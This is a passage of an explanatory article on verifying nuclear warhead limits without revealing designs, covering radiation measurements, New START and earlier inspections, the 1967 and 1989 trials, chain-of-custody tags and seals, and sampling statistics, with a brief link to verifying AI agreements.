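# Verifying nuclear warhead limits without revealing warhead designs, and what this offers AI agreements

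## What must be verified, and why can inspectors not simply look inside?

Nuclear warhead verification means checking a state's declarations about how many warheads it holds, which objects are warheads, and what happened to those it promised to dismantle. Since the late 1980s, laboratories in the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and China have built instruments to do this, but no inspector has yet used them under a treaty to confirm that an object is a warhead. Researchers who study agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this work because a state might similarly have to show what its data centres had computed without revealing the models it runs there.

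In the basic case, an inspector faces a sealed container. The host, meaning the state under inspection, has declared that the container holds a nuclear warhead. It may instead hold a hoax, which is a fake item presented as genuine, or a different type of warhead from the one declared. If the inspector could examine the contents, most of this doubt would go away, but the inspector would also learn how the host builds its weapons. No nuclear-armed state has been willing to allow that.

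Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have so far avoided verifying warheads themselves. According to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, the treaties attributed an agreed number of warheads to each missile silo, submarine or bomber, and inspectors verified these large, easily counted objects instead. A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage and the short-range ("tactical") ones, could not rely on this method, because stored warheads are not attached to a silo, submarine or bomber that inspectors could count.

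### Counting, confirming and dismantling

Such a treaty would set inspectors three separate tasks. Counting means making sure that each accountable item, as specialists call an object that the treaty counts, appears on the list once and only once. An inspector can do this well and still know nothing about the contents of the containers. Confirmation means establishing that a particular object is a warhead. (Yan and Glaser call this "authentication", a word that many specialists keep for checks on the measuring equipment.)

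Dismantlement is harder to follow because the inspector cannot watch the work inside the building. One container goes in and several come out, some with plutonium or uranium parts and others with explosives. To link the parts to the warhead, the inspector needs a chain of custody, which is unbroken evidence that an item is the same one seen earlier and that nobody has swapped or opened it. If the chain is broken, later measurements cannot always establish where an item came from. In the 1990s, American and Russian experts worked on ways to check that plutonium bound for storage at Mayak, in Russia, had come from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had first converted into unclassified forms, and Yan and Glaser note that it is impossible to verify whether such material came from warheads.

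How much each task matters depends on what the treaty requires. If it caps total warheads, the host has a reason to leave real warheads off its declaration. It gains nothing by declaring an empty box as a warhead, because the box would count toward the limit. If the treaty instead requires the host to dismantle a certain number of warheads, the host has a reason to hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

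### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, judges declarations by two standards that apply equally well to warhead declarations. A declaration must be correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it omits nothing it should include.

Inspectors can test correctness by sampling. Suppose a host declares 1,000 warheads, 50 of which are hoaxes, and inspectors pick 50 containers at random and apply a test that never errs. Each pick has about a 95 percent chance of being a genuine warhead, so the chance that all 50 are genuine is roughly 0.95^50, or a little under 8 percent. The inspectors would therefore detect the fraud more than nine times out of ten by testing a twentieth of the stock.

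Sampling cannot show that the host's list is complete. A warhead left off the list is not in any of the containers the inspectors choose from, so they cannot find it by sampling. They would have to search places across a whole country where the host says there is nothing, for an object that fits in a lorry and that satellites cannot detect by its radiation. Otherwise, they must rely on indirect evidence, such as production records, intelligence, and short-notice visits to undeclared sites. This evidence can raise or lower confidence, but it gives no figure comparable to the 8 percent above.

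Real tests can also falsely accept a hoax or falsely reject a genuine warhead. In the example above, a test that passed one hoax in five would raise the inspectors' chance of missing the fraud from under 8 percent to about 13 percent. If a test wrongly fails one genuine warhead in a hundred, an honest host has a roughly 40 percent chance of at least one failure in 50 inspections, and would then have to answer an accusation of cheating. A stricter pass mark reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

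These calculations assume that errors are accidental and independent, which is a poor assumption if the host is trying to deceive inspectors. A hoax design that fools the instrument once will probably fool it every time, so an average error rate measured on ordinary objects gives inspectors limited assurance. They also need to know how hard it would be to build a hoax that passes.

### What the host keeps secret

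Part of the secrecy is a treaty obligation. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. In Article I, each undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not "in any way to assist" a state without such weapons to make or acquire them. An inspector from a non-nuclear state who saw the inside of a warhead could learn design details that would help that state build one. The article is less of an obstacle to inspections between the United States and Russia, because its ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons.

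Domestic law restricts what inspectors can see. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies warhead designs as Restricted Data, which officials may not show to foreign inspectors unless the government declassifies it or a special agreement permits the exchange. Russia and China also treat their designs as state secrets. Governments rarely release design information, and they release little when they do. Yan and Glaser cite two US disclosures, that every US plutonium pit (the core of a warhead) contains at least 500 grams of plutonium and that 4 kilograms would hypothetically be enough for one explosive device. Neither figure gives the amount of plutonium in any particular warhead.

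Even if the law allowed it, a host would hesitate to show its warhead designs to a rival because they could expose weaknesses in its deterrent. An adversary that knew a warhead's materials and layout could better judge how well it would survive missile defences or work after decades in storage. This concern is strongest between the states most likely to sign a warhead treaty.

Negotiators therefore have to decide how much intrusion to accept in return for more confidence. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, put this balance first among the issues they wanted future negotiators to consider. Their project brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from states with and without nuclear weapons for three days, which included a simulated negotiation over how to verify warheads. Including both kinds of state matters because an inspection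 that Russia might accept from American inspectors could breach Article I if the team included members from non-nuclear states.

### What radiation gives away

An inspector who may not look inside a warhead can still measure the radiation it emits. According to Yan and Glaser, the public record suggests that nuclear weapons contain kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both. These metals are radioactive, and their radiation depends on their isotopes, which are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than 1 percent uranium-235. Weapon makers raise the share of uranium-235, often to around 90 percent. Weapon-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with a few percent of plutonium-240.

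Both elements emit gamma rays, which are high-energy photons. Each isotope emits them at its own set of energies, so a detector that sorts photons by energy can distinguish plutonium-239 from uranium-235 through the wall of a container. Plutonium is easier to detect because many of its gamma rays are energetic enough to escape. The main gamma ray of uranium-235 is low in energy, and the surrounding metal absorbs much of it. Yan and Glaser describe instruments that address this by irradiating the object from outside, which splits some of the nuclei and produces a stronger signal.

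Plutonium also emits neutrons. Some nuclei of plutonium-240 split spontaneously, and one gram of the isotope releases about a thousand neutrons per second. The neutrons come in small bursts because a single fission frees several at once, and each may set off further fissions before it leaves the metal. Highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons unless an outside source of radiation triggers fission.

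A physicist could work out much of the design from the same readings. The relative strength of the gamma rays from different isotopes shows the composition of the plutonium. A single isotope emits gamma rays at several energies, and heavy material absorbs the less energetic ones more readily, so the pattern of missing gamma rays indicates what surrounds the plutonium and how thick that material is. The size and timing of the neutron bursts depend on the plutonium's mass and shape.

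A cruder detector would reveal less but be easier to fool. If it detected only plutonium, any container with some plutonium in it would pass as a warhead. To rule out such fakes, inspectors have to measure more of the features that distinguish a warhead, many of which are classified. Designers of inspection systems usually address this with an information barrier, equipment and procedures that take the sensitive measurement and release only an agreed result, often pass or fail. Yan and Glaser do not expect any host to accept radiation measurements without such protection.

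### The end of New START

No treaty now in force would give inspectors a chance to use any of this. New START, the last agreement to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms*. Its on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the caps. Shortly before the treaty expired, the US State Department estimated that Russia had not exceeded them significantly, CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reported, though American inspectors had not visited a Russian base for almost six years.

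The treaty counted only strategic warheads that were deployed and ready for use, and excluded stored warheads and tactical weapons. RBC's *Кремль рассказал, без чего невозможно заключение нового ДСНВ* quotes estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Russia had 4,309 warheads and the United States had 3,700 in January 2025, so the treaty's ceiling of 1,550 covered less than half of either arsenal.

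No agreement with inspections has replaced it. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump turned the offer down, and in December 2026 the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China, either separately or together.

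The United States says a new agreement must include China. On the eve of New START's expiry, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called a deal without Beijing "impossible" because of the size and growth of China's stockpile, CBS News reported. Trump has asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" to replace New START.

Russia wants to begin arms control talks with the United States alone, but its statements about when have varied. In January 2026 Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that a new treaty could not ignore the French and British arsenals, according to RBC. In May Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Moscow had suspended its dialogue with Washington on strategic stability and arms control, and would not resume it until the United States "significantly changes" its approach, according to *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US* (Aris,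 2026). By 28 September Peskov was saying that talks were overdue and would require "very lengthy, painstaking expert negotiations", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'* (2026). On 17 November he repeated that Russia and the United States should discuss the subject first, as the two largest nuclear powers, according to RIA Novosti's *Контроль над вооружениями должен обсуждаться Россией и США, заявил Песков* (2026).

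China has long refused to join. In February, its Foreign Ministry said that Chinese forces were "not at all on the same scale" as those of the other two and that China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at the current stage", CBS News reported. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet talks since then between Washington and Beijing, and a CNN report that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal.

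On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The declaration they issued, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but contains no limits and does not mention verification. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will engage in arms control. It is too early to tell whether this marks a change of policy.

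Proposals for what might follow are modest. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. More ambitiously, it suggests that all three states voluntarily commit to New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, without a formal verification system. Even that would limit only delivery vehicles and leave the number of warheads in storage unchecked.

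## What have inspectors been allowed to check so far?

Arms control treaties count missiles, submarines and bombers instead of warheads, so inspectors can check them without learning how the warheads are designed. Inspectors have come closer to the warheads over time, and under one treaty they took radiation readings from armed missiles. Two trials with real weapons, in 1967 and 1989, went further than the treaty inspections.

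### Missiles and factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty did not require either country to destroy warheads. Before eliminating a missile, a country could remove the nuclear device and keep it.

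The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which had an intercontinental range, and inspectors could not reliably tell the two apart by eye when the missiles were in their launch canisters. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a neutron detector that inspectors could use to distinguish them without much disruption to the base. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the strength of the neutron signal varied differently along the two canisters. Inspectors compared their readings with the patterns they expected from each type.

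This was a radiation measurement of real warheads under a treaty, and the Soviet Union accepted it because it revealed so little. The detector counted neutrons but did not record gamma-ray energies. Inspectors used the reading to identify the missile and assumed that its warheads were genuine.

The SS-25 was also the reason American inspectors lived for two decades outside a factory in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and now assembled the permitted SS-25, so the Soviet Union could have hidden SS-20 production there. The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant permanently and check every departing vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20 stage. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could have a missile canister opened, and from 1990 they also had an X-ray machine that imaged part of the missile inside its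 canister. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Watching a factory gate gave much better evidence that a country had declared all its missiles than visits to declared bases could, because every missile leaving the plant had to pass the inspectors, declared or not. This worked only because missiles are large and few factories can make them.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, kept inspectors at Votkinsk until it expired in December 2009. START counted a fixed number of warheads for each missile of a given type. A missile assigned ten warheads counted as ten toward the limit even if it carried six, and inspectors checked only that it carried no more than ten. They looked at the front of the missile, where the host could cover the warheads. In its compliance reports, the United States complained that some Russian covers made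 the objects underneath hard to count.

### A New START inspection

New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, replaced these fixed numbers with a count of what each missile actually carried. The two sides exchanged data twice a year on their missiles, launchers and warheads, and notified each other of changes in between. Each missile also had a unique identifying number.

To check warheads, the inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, and named the base only after the team had landed. The host then had to stop moving missiles at the base. When the inspectors arrived, officers told them how many missiles were deployed there and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors then chose a missile to check.

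The host's crew prepared the front section out of the inspectors' sight. They put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle, the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. The inspectors then counted the covered objects and compared the total with the number the officers had given them. They did not measure the objects to see whether they were nuclear, because passing off a fake as a warhead would only have used up part of the host's own limit.

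The host might, however, claim that an object was not a warhead but, for instance, a decoy or a piece of equipment. Inspectors could then check it with a neutron detector. They first measured the background radiation at the site, then measured the object. If the second reading was no higher than the background would explain, they accepted that the object was not nuclear.

A host can easily agree to this test because measuring a non-nuclear object reveals no nuclear secrets. The result is also much easier to interpret than that of a test for the presence of a warhead. Many things emit neutrons, so a high reading would not prove that an object was a weapon, but a low reading rules out an unshielded warhead containing kilograms of plutonium. A low reading is weaker evidence against a weapon made only with highly enriched uranium, which emits few neutrons.

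Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places such as storage and repair sites for non-deployed missiles and launchers. If a host had put an extra warhead on one in ten of its missiles, and inspectors checked one missile at random on each of the ten base visits, they would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation in a year and an 88 percent chance over two years. This check did not cover bombers. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

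The US State Department counted 328 inspections by the two countries. At the maximum rate, they would have carried out 324 in nine full years, so both sides used nearly all of their allowance until the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020.

Political disputes kept inspections from resuming. When Washington tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, saying that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. The treaty's commission for handling disputes was due to meet in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed the meeting shortly beforehand. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet. After Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks later, the data exchanges also ended, so inspectors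 would no longer have had the declarations they needed to check anything.

### Real weapons and fakes in 1967

Long before these treaties, the United States tested whether inspectors could verify the destruction of warheads. It had proposed that the two superpowers dismantle nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses, 60,000 kilograms from the American side and 40,000 from the Soviet side. Officials wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn if they watched. The trial, Field Test 34 (FT-34), ran from June to October 1967 at four American weapon plants. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the final report on it.

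The organisers presented 72 objects for dismantlement, of which 40 were nuclear weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving American officers with experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry, worked in teams of two or four. They had to call each object real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. They received more access in stages as the test went on.

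| What inspectors could do | Correct calls, all objects | Correct calls, real weapons | Correct calls, hoaxes | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, weigh and measure the outside | 48% | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Take photographs, count neutrons and measure gamma-ray energies | 75% | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Study X-ray images | 80% | 95% | 62% | 112 |

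The inspectors in the first row scored 48 percent, which is worse than if they had called every object real without inspecting any. That would have been right 40 times out of 72, or 56 percent of the time. The inspectors did worse because they missed almost all the hoaxes and also rejected 15 percent of the real weapons.

The scores depend heavily on which hoaxes the organisers chose. The organisers designed three of the four types to be exposed at successively higher levels of access, and the fourth to pass at every level. Under that design, inspectors with X-ray images should have identified 75 percent of the hoaxes, but they identified 62 percent. A host with more time and money might have built more convincing hoaxes.

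Greater access also exposed more classified information. The last column counts the classified facts that inspectors could have learned across the whole exercise, counting repeats. X-ray images raised the share of correct calls by only five percentage points but nearly doubled the number of facts exposed. The inspectors noticed or recorded about 56 percent of these facts, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed to their limited skill. A trained intelligence officer would presumably have picked up more.

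A count of items gives trivial and important secrets equal weight, so after the test the organisers asked weapons experts to rate how much the information at each level would be worth to a foreign state. The average rating rose from 8.6 at the lowest level to 27.4 with radiation detectors and 97.2 with X-rays. Full access to the dismantlement, which the field test did not try, scored 445.2, partly because a few experts gave it extremely high ratings. The experts thought the Soviet Union would find X-ray images more useful than readings showing which nuclear materials a weapon contained, but that a country without nuclear weapons would find the readings more useful.

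Inspectors learned much of the classified information without looking at weapons. They worked out classified dimensions from empty shipping containers and from tools made to fit particular parts. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysing it revealed another secret. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (1967), which ran the American weapons programme, concluded that a purpose-built plant could remove these clues. The final report estimated that such a plant could cut the number of classified items exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one, though inspectors would still be guessing about the weapons. If inspectors used X-rays, 59 items would still be exposed, because most of those secrets were in the images themselves.

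The inspectors fared worst in the laboratory, where they checked the uranium and plutonium that came out of the dismantled weapons. Plant staff falsified 187 of the 504 steps in the analysis, and the inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment failed or an employee made a mistake. Three professional scientists from one of the plants then checked a set of 12 falsified steps and caught none. The agency called a 4 percent detection rate a "substantial risk for the evader", since a single discovery could expose the whole scheme. That seems too optimistic, given that the report also calls the tricks fairly simple and the plant staff got better at them as the test went on. The report more usefully recommended giving inspectors complete control of the laboratory.

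Weighing everything that entered and left the plants was also inconclusive. In one batch, the inspectors' figures differed by 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). This was 3 percent of the weight of the weapons, but it equalled 93 percent of the weight of all the nuclear material recovered from a batch.

The report concluded that inspectors would need access to the whole process to be reasonably certain that real weapons were being destroyed. A later exercise on paper supports this conclusion: fifteen specialists from weapons laboratories, working in teams of three, correctly identified an average of 79 percent of the objects with the X-ray data, and all of them with full details of the dismantlement. Later researchers turned to information barriers, which nobody tried in 1967. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, traces that work from FT-34 onwards.

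### A Soviet cruise missile in 1989

No foreigner had taken part in FT-34. Foreign scientists first measured radiation from a working nuclear warhead on 5 July 1989, aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union wanted START to limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships. The United States, which had more of them, argued that nobody could verify such a limit, and the US Navy did not want to reveal which of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

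The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organised the experiment to show that detectors could find the warheads. The American government discouraged its scientists from going, according to Cliff and colleagues, because it feared that the Soviet Union would ask to visit an American ship in return. Cochran, who led the American team, writes in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that he later heard Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered the navy to provide the warhead over the objections of a senior weapons designer.

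The *Slava* carried one nuclear missile in a launch tube above the deck. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports readings from a germanium detector, which measures gamma-ray energies precisely. The detector registered 393 counts per second on the tube directly above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it, and 11 on the open deck about 30 metres away. The gamma-ray energies identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. They also showed traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have made the weapon's uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel.

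The detector had to be very close. In a ten-minute measurement from above, it could probably have identified both weapon materials, plutonium and uranium, at about 4 metres. From the side of the tube, where more metal was in the way, the range fell to 3 metres for plutonium and 1.5 metres for uranium. Looking for a rise in total radiation would not have helped much, because the natural background varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres of the ship. Fetter and colleagues also accepted that a host could hide a warhead behind shielding, although inspectors might find the shielding by eye or with a simple radiation test.

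Soviet scientists had brought their own instruments. Helicopters carrying large neutron detectors found the warhead from about 70 metres, but the detectors could only locate a source of neutrons, not identify the type of weapon. A system on a vessel alongside missed the warhead because radioactivity in the cruiser's steel masked the signal, and another on shore missed it because it was too far away. Soviet researchers later told Cochran that the helicopters had already been used to spy on American ships and could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one.

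Whether the American measurement gave away anything important is still disputed. The team believed that a reading of less than an hour, taken from only a few positions, contained too little information to work out a design from scratch. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, started with known American designs, calculated what radiation each would emit, and looked for the best match to the reading. Cochran was told that they had inferred the general type of warhead, which he thought harmless. Because this method relies on known designs, the same reading can reveal more to a state with nuclear weapons than to one without them.

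Soviet officials also failed to hold the measurement to their ten-minute limit. A KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce it, but the Americans collected data for 24 minutes because they left the detector running while they set it up and calibrated it. A time limit offers the host little protection if the host cannot tell when the instrument is recording.

The experiment did not bring sea-launched cruise missiles into START. The two governments instead agreed on a separate ceiling of 880 deployed nuclear missiles of this type with ranges over 600 kilometres, and on yearly declarations of their plans, with no inspections to check either.

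### Stored, tactical and retired warheads

All the treaty inspections described here began with a missile, a launcher or a bomber, so they could not follow a warhead once the host had taken it off its missile and sent it to a depot. The warhead might stay there, go to a plant to be dismantled or return to a missile later. An inspector who counted four covered objects on a missile that used to carry six could not find out what had happened to the other two.

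Tactical warheads have never been part of this system. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that their navies would take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and that some would be destroyed. Cochran notes that both countries carried out these withdrawals, which were among the largest of the period, without a treaty or joint verification, so neither has an inspection record it can use to work out how many such weapons the other kept.

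Inspectors also could not make up for this by searching with detectors. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) estimated that simple radiation counters could find an ordinary, unshielded warhead from tens of metres away. That range is useful on a ship or at the door of a bunker, but inspectors would first need to know which ship or bunker to check.

The closest thing to an inspection record for retired warheads is still FT-34, in which American officers inspected weapons that their own government had agreed to show them.

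## How can a warhead be tracked without revealing where the arsenal is?

Inspectors could follow a warhead from its missile to a depot and on to a dismantlement plant without seeing it, by marking its container and checking the marks at each stop. They would also need a list to check the marks against. The host would need to protect this list as well as its warhead designs, because a complete list gives the location of every weapon, which an enemy could use to plan an attack. Researchers have therefore proposed cryptographic methods that commit a host to such a list while showing inspectors only small parts of it.

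### From the missile to the dismantlement plant

*Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 study by an arms control committee of the US National Academies, describes how inspectors could follow a warhead through its life. When a host retires a warhead from a missile, for example, the host's crew lifts it off and puts it in a container. Inspectors then begin the chain of custody by attaching a tag that identifies the container and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it.

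The simplest tag is a serial number or bar code, but a host could easily print a second one. A reflective particle tag is much harder to copy. It is a patch of clear acrylic containing tiny reflective particles that set in random positions. Inspectors photograph the pattern of glints when they apply the patch and compare that photograph with a new one at each later check. To pass off another container as the tagged one, the host would have to reproduce the pattern particle by particle. Inspectors can also identify a container by marks it already has, such as the microscopic texture of its metal or of the weld around its lid.

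A seal only has to leave a permanent record that someone opened the container, not keep them out. One design passes a bundle of optical fibres through the container's hasp. Light shone through the bundle produces a pattern that is extremely hard to reproduce, so the device works as both tag and seal. Inspectors need both, because a tag alone might identify a container that the host had since emptied. Other seals have their own power supply and can report tampering from a distance.

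Inspectors can watch the container on its way to a storage depot, and they check its tag and seal at the gate. Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, built a prototype that uses a cheap video camera and a transmitter to monitor the seal during the journey. At the depot, cameras, motion sensors and radiation detectors outside each bunker door can send encrypted data to a distant monitoring station, and the host would give several days' notice before opening the door. Los Alamos also built a system for the inside of a bunker. Inspectors cover each container with a blanket that holds magnets and a radio tag, and a camera and a magnetic-field sensor trigger an alarm if anything moves.

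Inspectors can monitor the depot's exits too, as they did at the missile factory in Votkinsk. Warheads are harder to detect than missiles because they are much smaller and easier to disguise. Inspectors would look inside departing vehicles and scan them with neutron and gamma-ray detectors. If they found a container large enough to hold a shielded warhead, they could place a weak radiation source on one side and a detector on the other to see whether something inside was absorbing the radiation. If doubts remained, the host would have to prove that the object was not a weapon.

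Custody is hardest to maintain at the dismantlement plant, where the host has to break the seal and take the warhead out of its tagged container. The National Academies propose treating the room itself as a sealed container. Before work starts, inspectors search the empty room for hidden doors and nuclear material. They then wait outside while the host's technicians take the warhead in and separate its parts. Inspectors put new tags and seals on every container that comes out with nuclear material in it, and scan the others to confirm they hold none. They repeat this in each subsequent room until the plutonium pit and the secondary (the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon) are in their own sealed containers.

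Hosts might find it less intrusive if inspectors watched only the plant's gates, but these plants are so large that inspectors could hardly rule out warheads or parts hidden inside. Other proposals involve marking the warhead's parts before it enters the plant. Inspectors could irradiate the warhead with neutrons, which would leave a recognisable gamma-ray signature in its plutonium and uranium, but this requires a strong neutron source and the host could probably fake the signature. In "pit stuffing", the host inserts an object, such as a wire, into a hollow pit so that nobody can remove it without taking the pit apart. An X-ray of a small part of the pit would show the wire before and after dismantlement. The wire would also make the weapon unusable immediately.

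The parts finally go into a store. A 1999 draft agreement for the Russian store at Mayak would have let American inspectors choose up to 120 storage shafts a year, check the tags in them and scan one container from each. This would have given them a better than 99 percent chance of detecting a violation that affected 4 percent of the containers. The two governments had not agreed on the rules by early 2005.

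### Weaknesses of tags and seals

Hosts are wary of letting a foreign device touch a live weapon, because it might make the weapon less safe or collect intelligence. One proposal is to keep the tag beside the warhead. The host receives one "buddy tag" for each warhead that the treaty allows. When inspectors arrive at short notice, the host must show them a tag next to every warhead at the site. A motion sensor in the tag records whether anyone has moved it since the inspectors announced their visit, so the host cannot bring in tags from another site to cover extra warheads. Buddy tags can help verify a limit on the number of warheads, but they do not provide a chain of custody, because the host can put any tag beside any warhead.

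Someone might defeat the tags and seals that inspectors attach by copying them, removing and replacing them without leaving a trace, or interfering with the equipment that reads them. The host may have years to try, because it holds the container between inspections. The National Academies want cheating to be much slower and more expensive than detecting it, but they do not expect any device to be unbeatable. They recommend testing the whole procedure for weaknesses, including how inspectors apply, check and remove the device. An inexpensive seal may be the best choice if inspectors can check it quickly on site and take a few away for laboratory analysis. To address the host's worries about espionage, the two sides could design and build the devices together, and each could take apart a random sample of the other's.

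Seals can also break by accident. A damaged seal on an honest host's container looks much like evidence of cheating, and the inspectors can no longer be sure what is inside.

### Custody of what?

Even a perfect chain of custody shows only that an item is the same one as before. If the host put a hoax in the container at the start, inspectors would follow the hoax to the dismantlement plant and watch the host destroy it.

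*Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000), from the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's warheads, distinguishes confirming that an object is a warhead from establishing where it came from. A measurement may show that an object is a warhead, but not that it came from the stockpile that the treaty is reducing. A host could, for example, build a crude device just to have it dismantled. Inspectors therefore need custody records and other information about the host's arsenal to establish a warhead's origin, as well as a measurement or some other reason to believe that it is a warhead.

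Where inspectors find a warhead can give them reason to believe it is real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors and hosts together pick a weapon at random. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes, so the inspectors have good reason to think the weapon is real. Both sides then escort it under seal to the examination site. Inspectors would have less reason to trust a container from a depot than a warhead taken from a missile, because the host could keep a fake in the depot without losing military strength.

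### How many items must inspectors check?

Suppose a host has declared 1,500 items and 15 of the entries are false, perhaps because a container is empty or is not where the host says it is. Inspectors pick 100 entries at random. The chance that the first is accurate is 1,485 in 1,500. If it is, the chance that the second is accurate is 1,484 in 1,499, and so on. Multiplying the 100 fractions gives 0.35, the chance that inspectors find nothing wrong, so they have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one false entry.

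With N declared items, M false ones and n draws, the chance of drawing at least one false item is:

P = 1 − [(N − M)! × (N − n)!] / [N! × (N − M − n)!]

N! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. If the sample is less than about a tenth of the stock, the National Academies use a simpler formula, P = 1 − (1 − F)^n, where F is the fraction of items that are false. In this example it gives 63 percent. The exact figure is slightly higher because inspectors never pick the same item twice.

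| Declared items | False items | Items drawn | Chance of drawing at least one false item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15 | 100 | 65% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 200 | 88% |
| 1,500 | 5 | 100 | 29% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 15,000 | 150 | 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 15 | 100 | 99.8% |

If the share of false items stays the same, checking 100 randomly chosen items works almost as well for an arsenal of 15,000 as for one of 1,500. The share of false items matters much more. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one in a large stock, inspectors need to check 22 items if a tenth are false, but 230 if only one in a hundred is. A fixed number of false items becomes easier to detect as an arsenal shrinks, because they make up a larger share of it.

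Inspectors can reduce the work by sampling bunkers instead of individual warheads. The National Academies imagine a host with 500 bunkers that declares ten warheads in each but has secretly put 20 in 100 of them. Inspectors who open ten bunkers at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one with more warheads than declared. The host could lower that chance by concentrating the 1,000 extra warheads in fewer bunkers. If it put about two dozen warheads in each, as some bunkers hold, it would need roughly 71 bunkers, and the inspectors' chance would fall to 79 percent.

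With tags, inspectors can detect a violation on a single visit without counting every warhead. If a treaty allows 1,500 warheads and inspectors have issued 1,500 tags, a host with 1,515 warheads has 15 without a tag. An inspector who finds any one of those 15 has evidence of a violation.

When a host passes inspection, the probability that it is complying depends on both the chance of catching a cheat and what the inspectors believed beforehand. Suppose 100 checks have a 65 percent chance of catching a cheat, and they find nothing wrong. If the inspectors thought beforehand that there was a 90 percent chance that the host was complying, the figure rises to 96 percent. If they began at 50 percent, it rises only to 74 percent. The formula is C′ = C / [1 − P(1 − C)], where C is the probability of compliance before the inspection, C′ is the probability afterwards, and P is the chance of catching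 a cheat.

All these figures hold only if inspectors recognise a false item when they draw one and the host can neither predict their choice nor respond to it. The National Academies therefore propose that a depot stop moving weapons as soon as inspectors name it for inspection, and keep its bunkers closed until the inspection ends.

### Why states will not hand over the list

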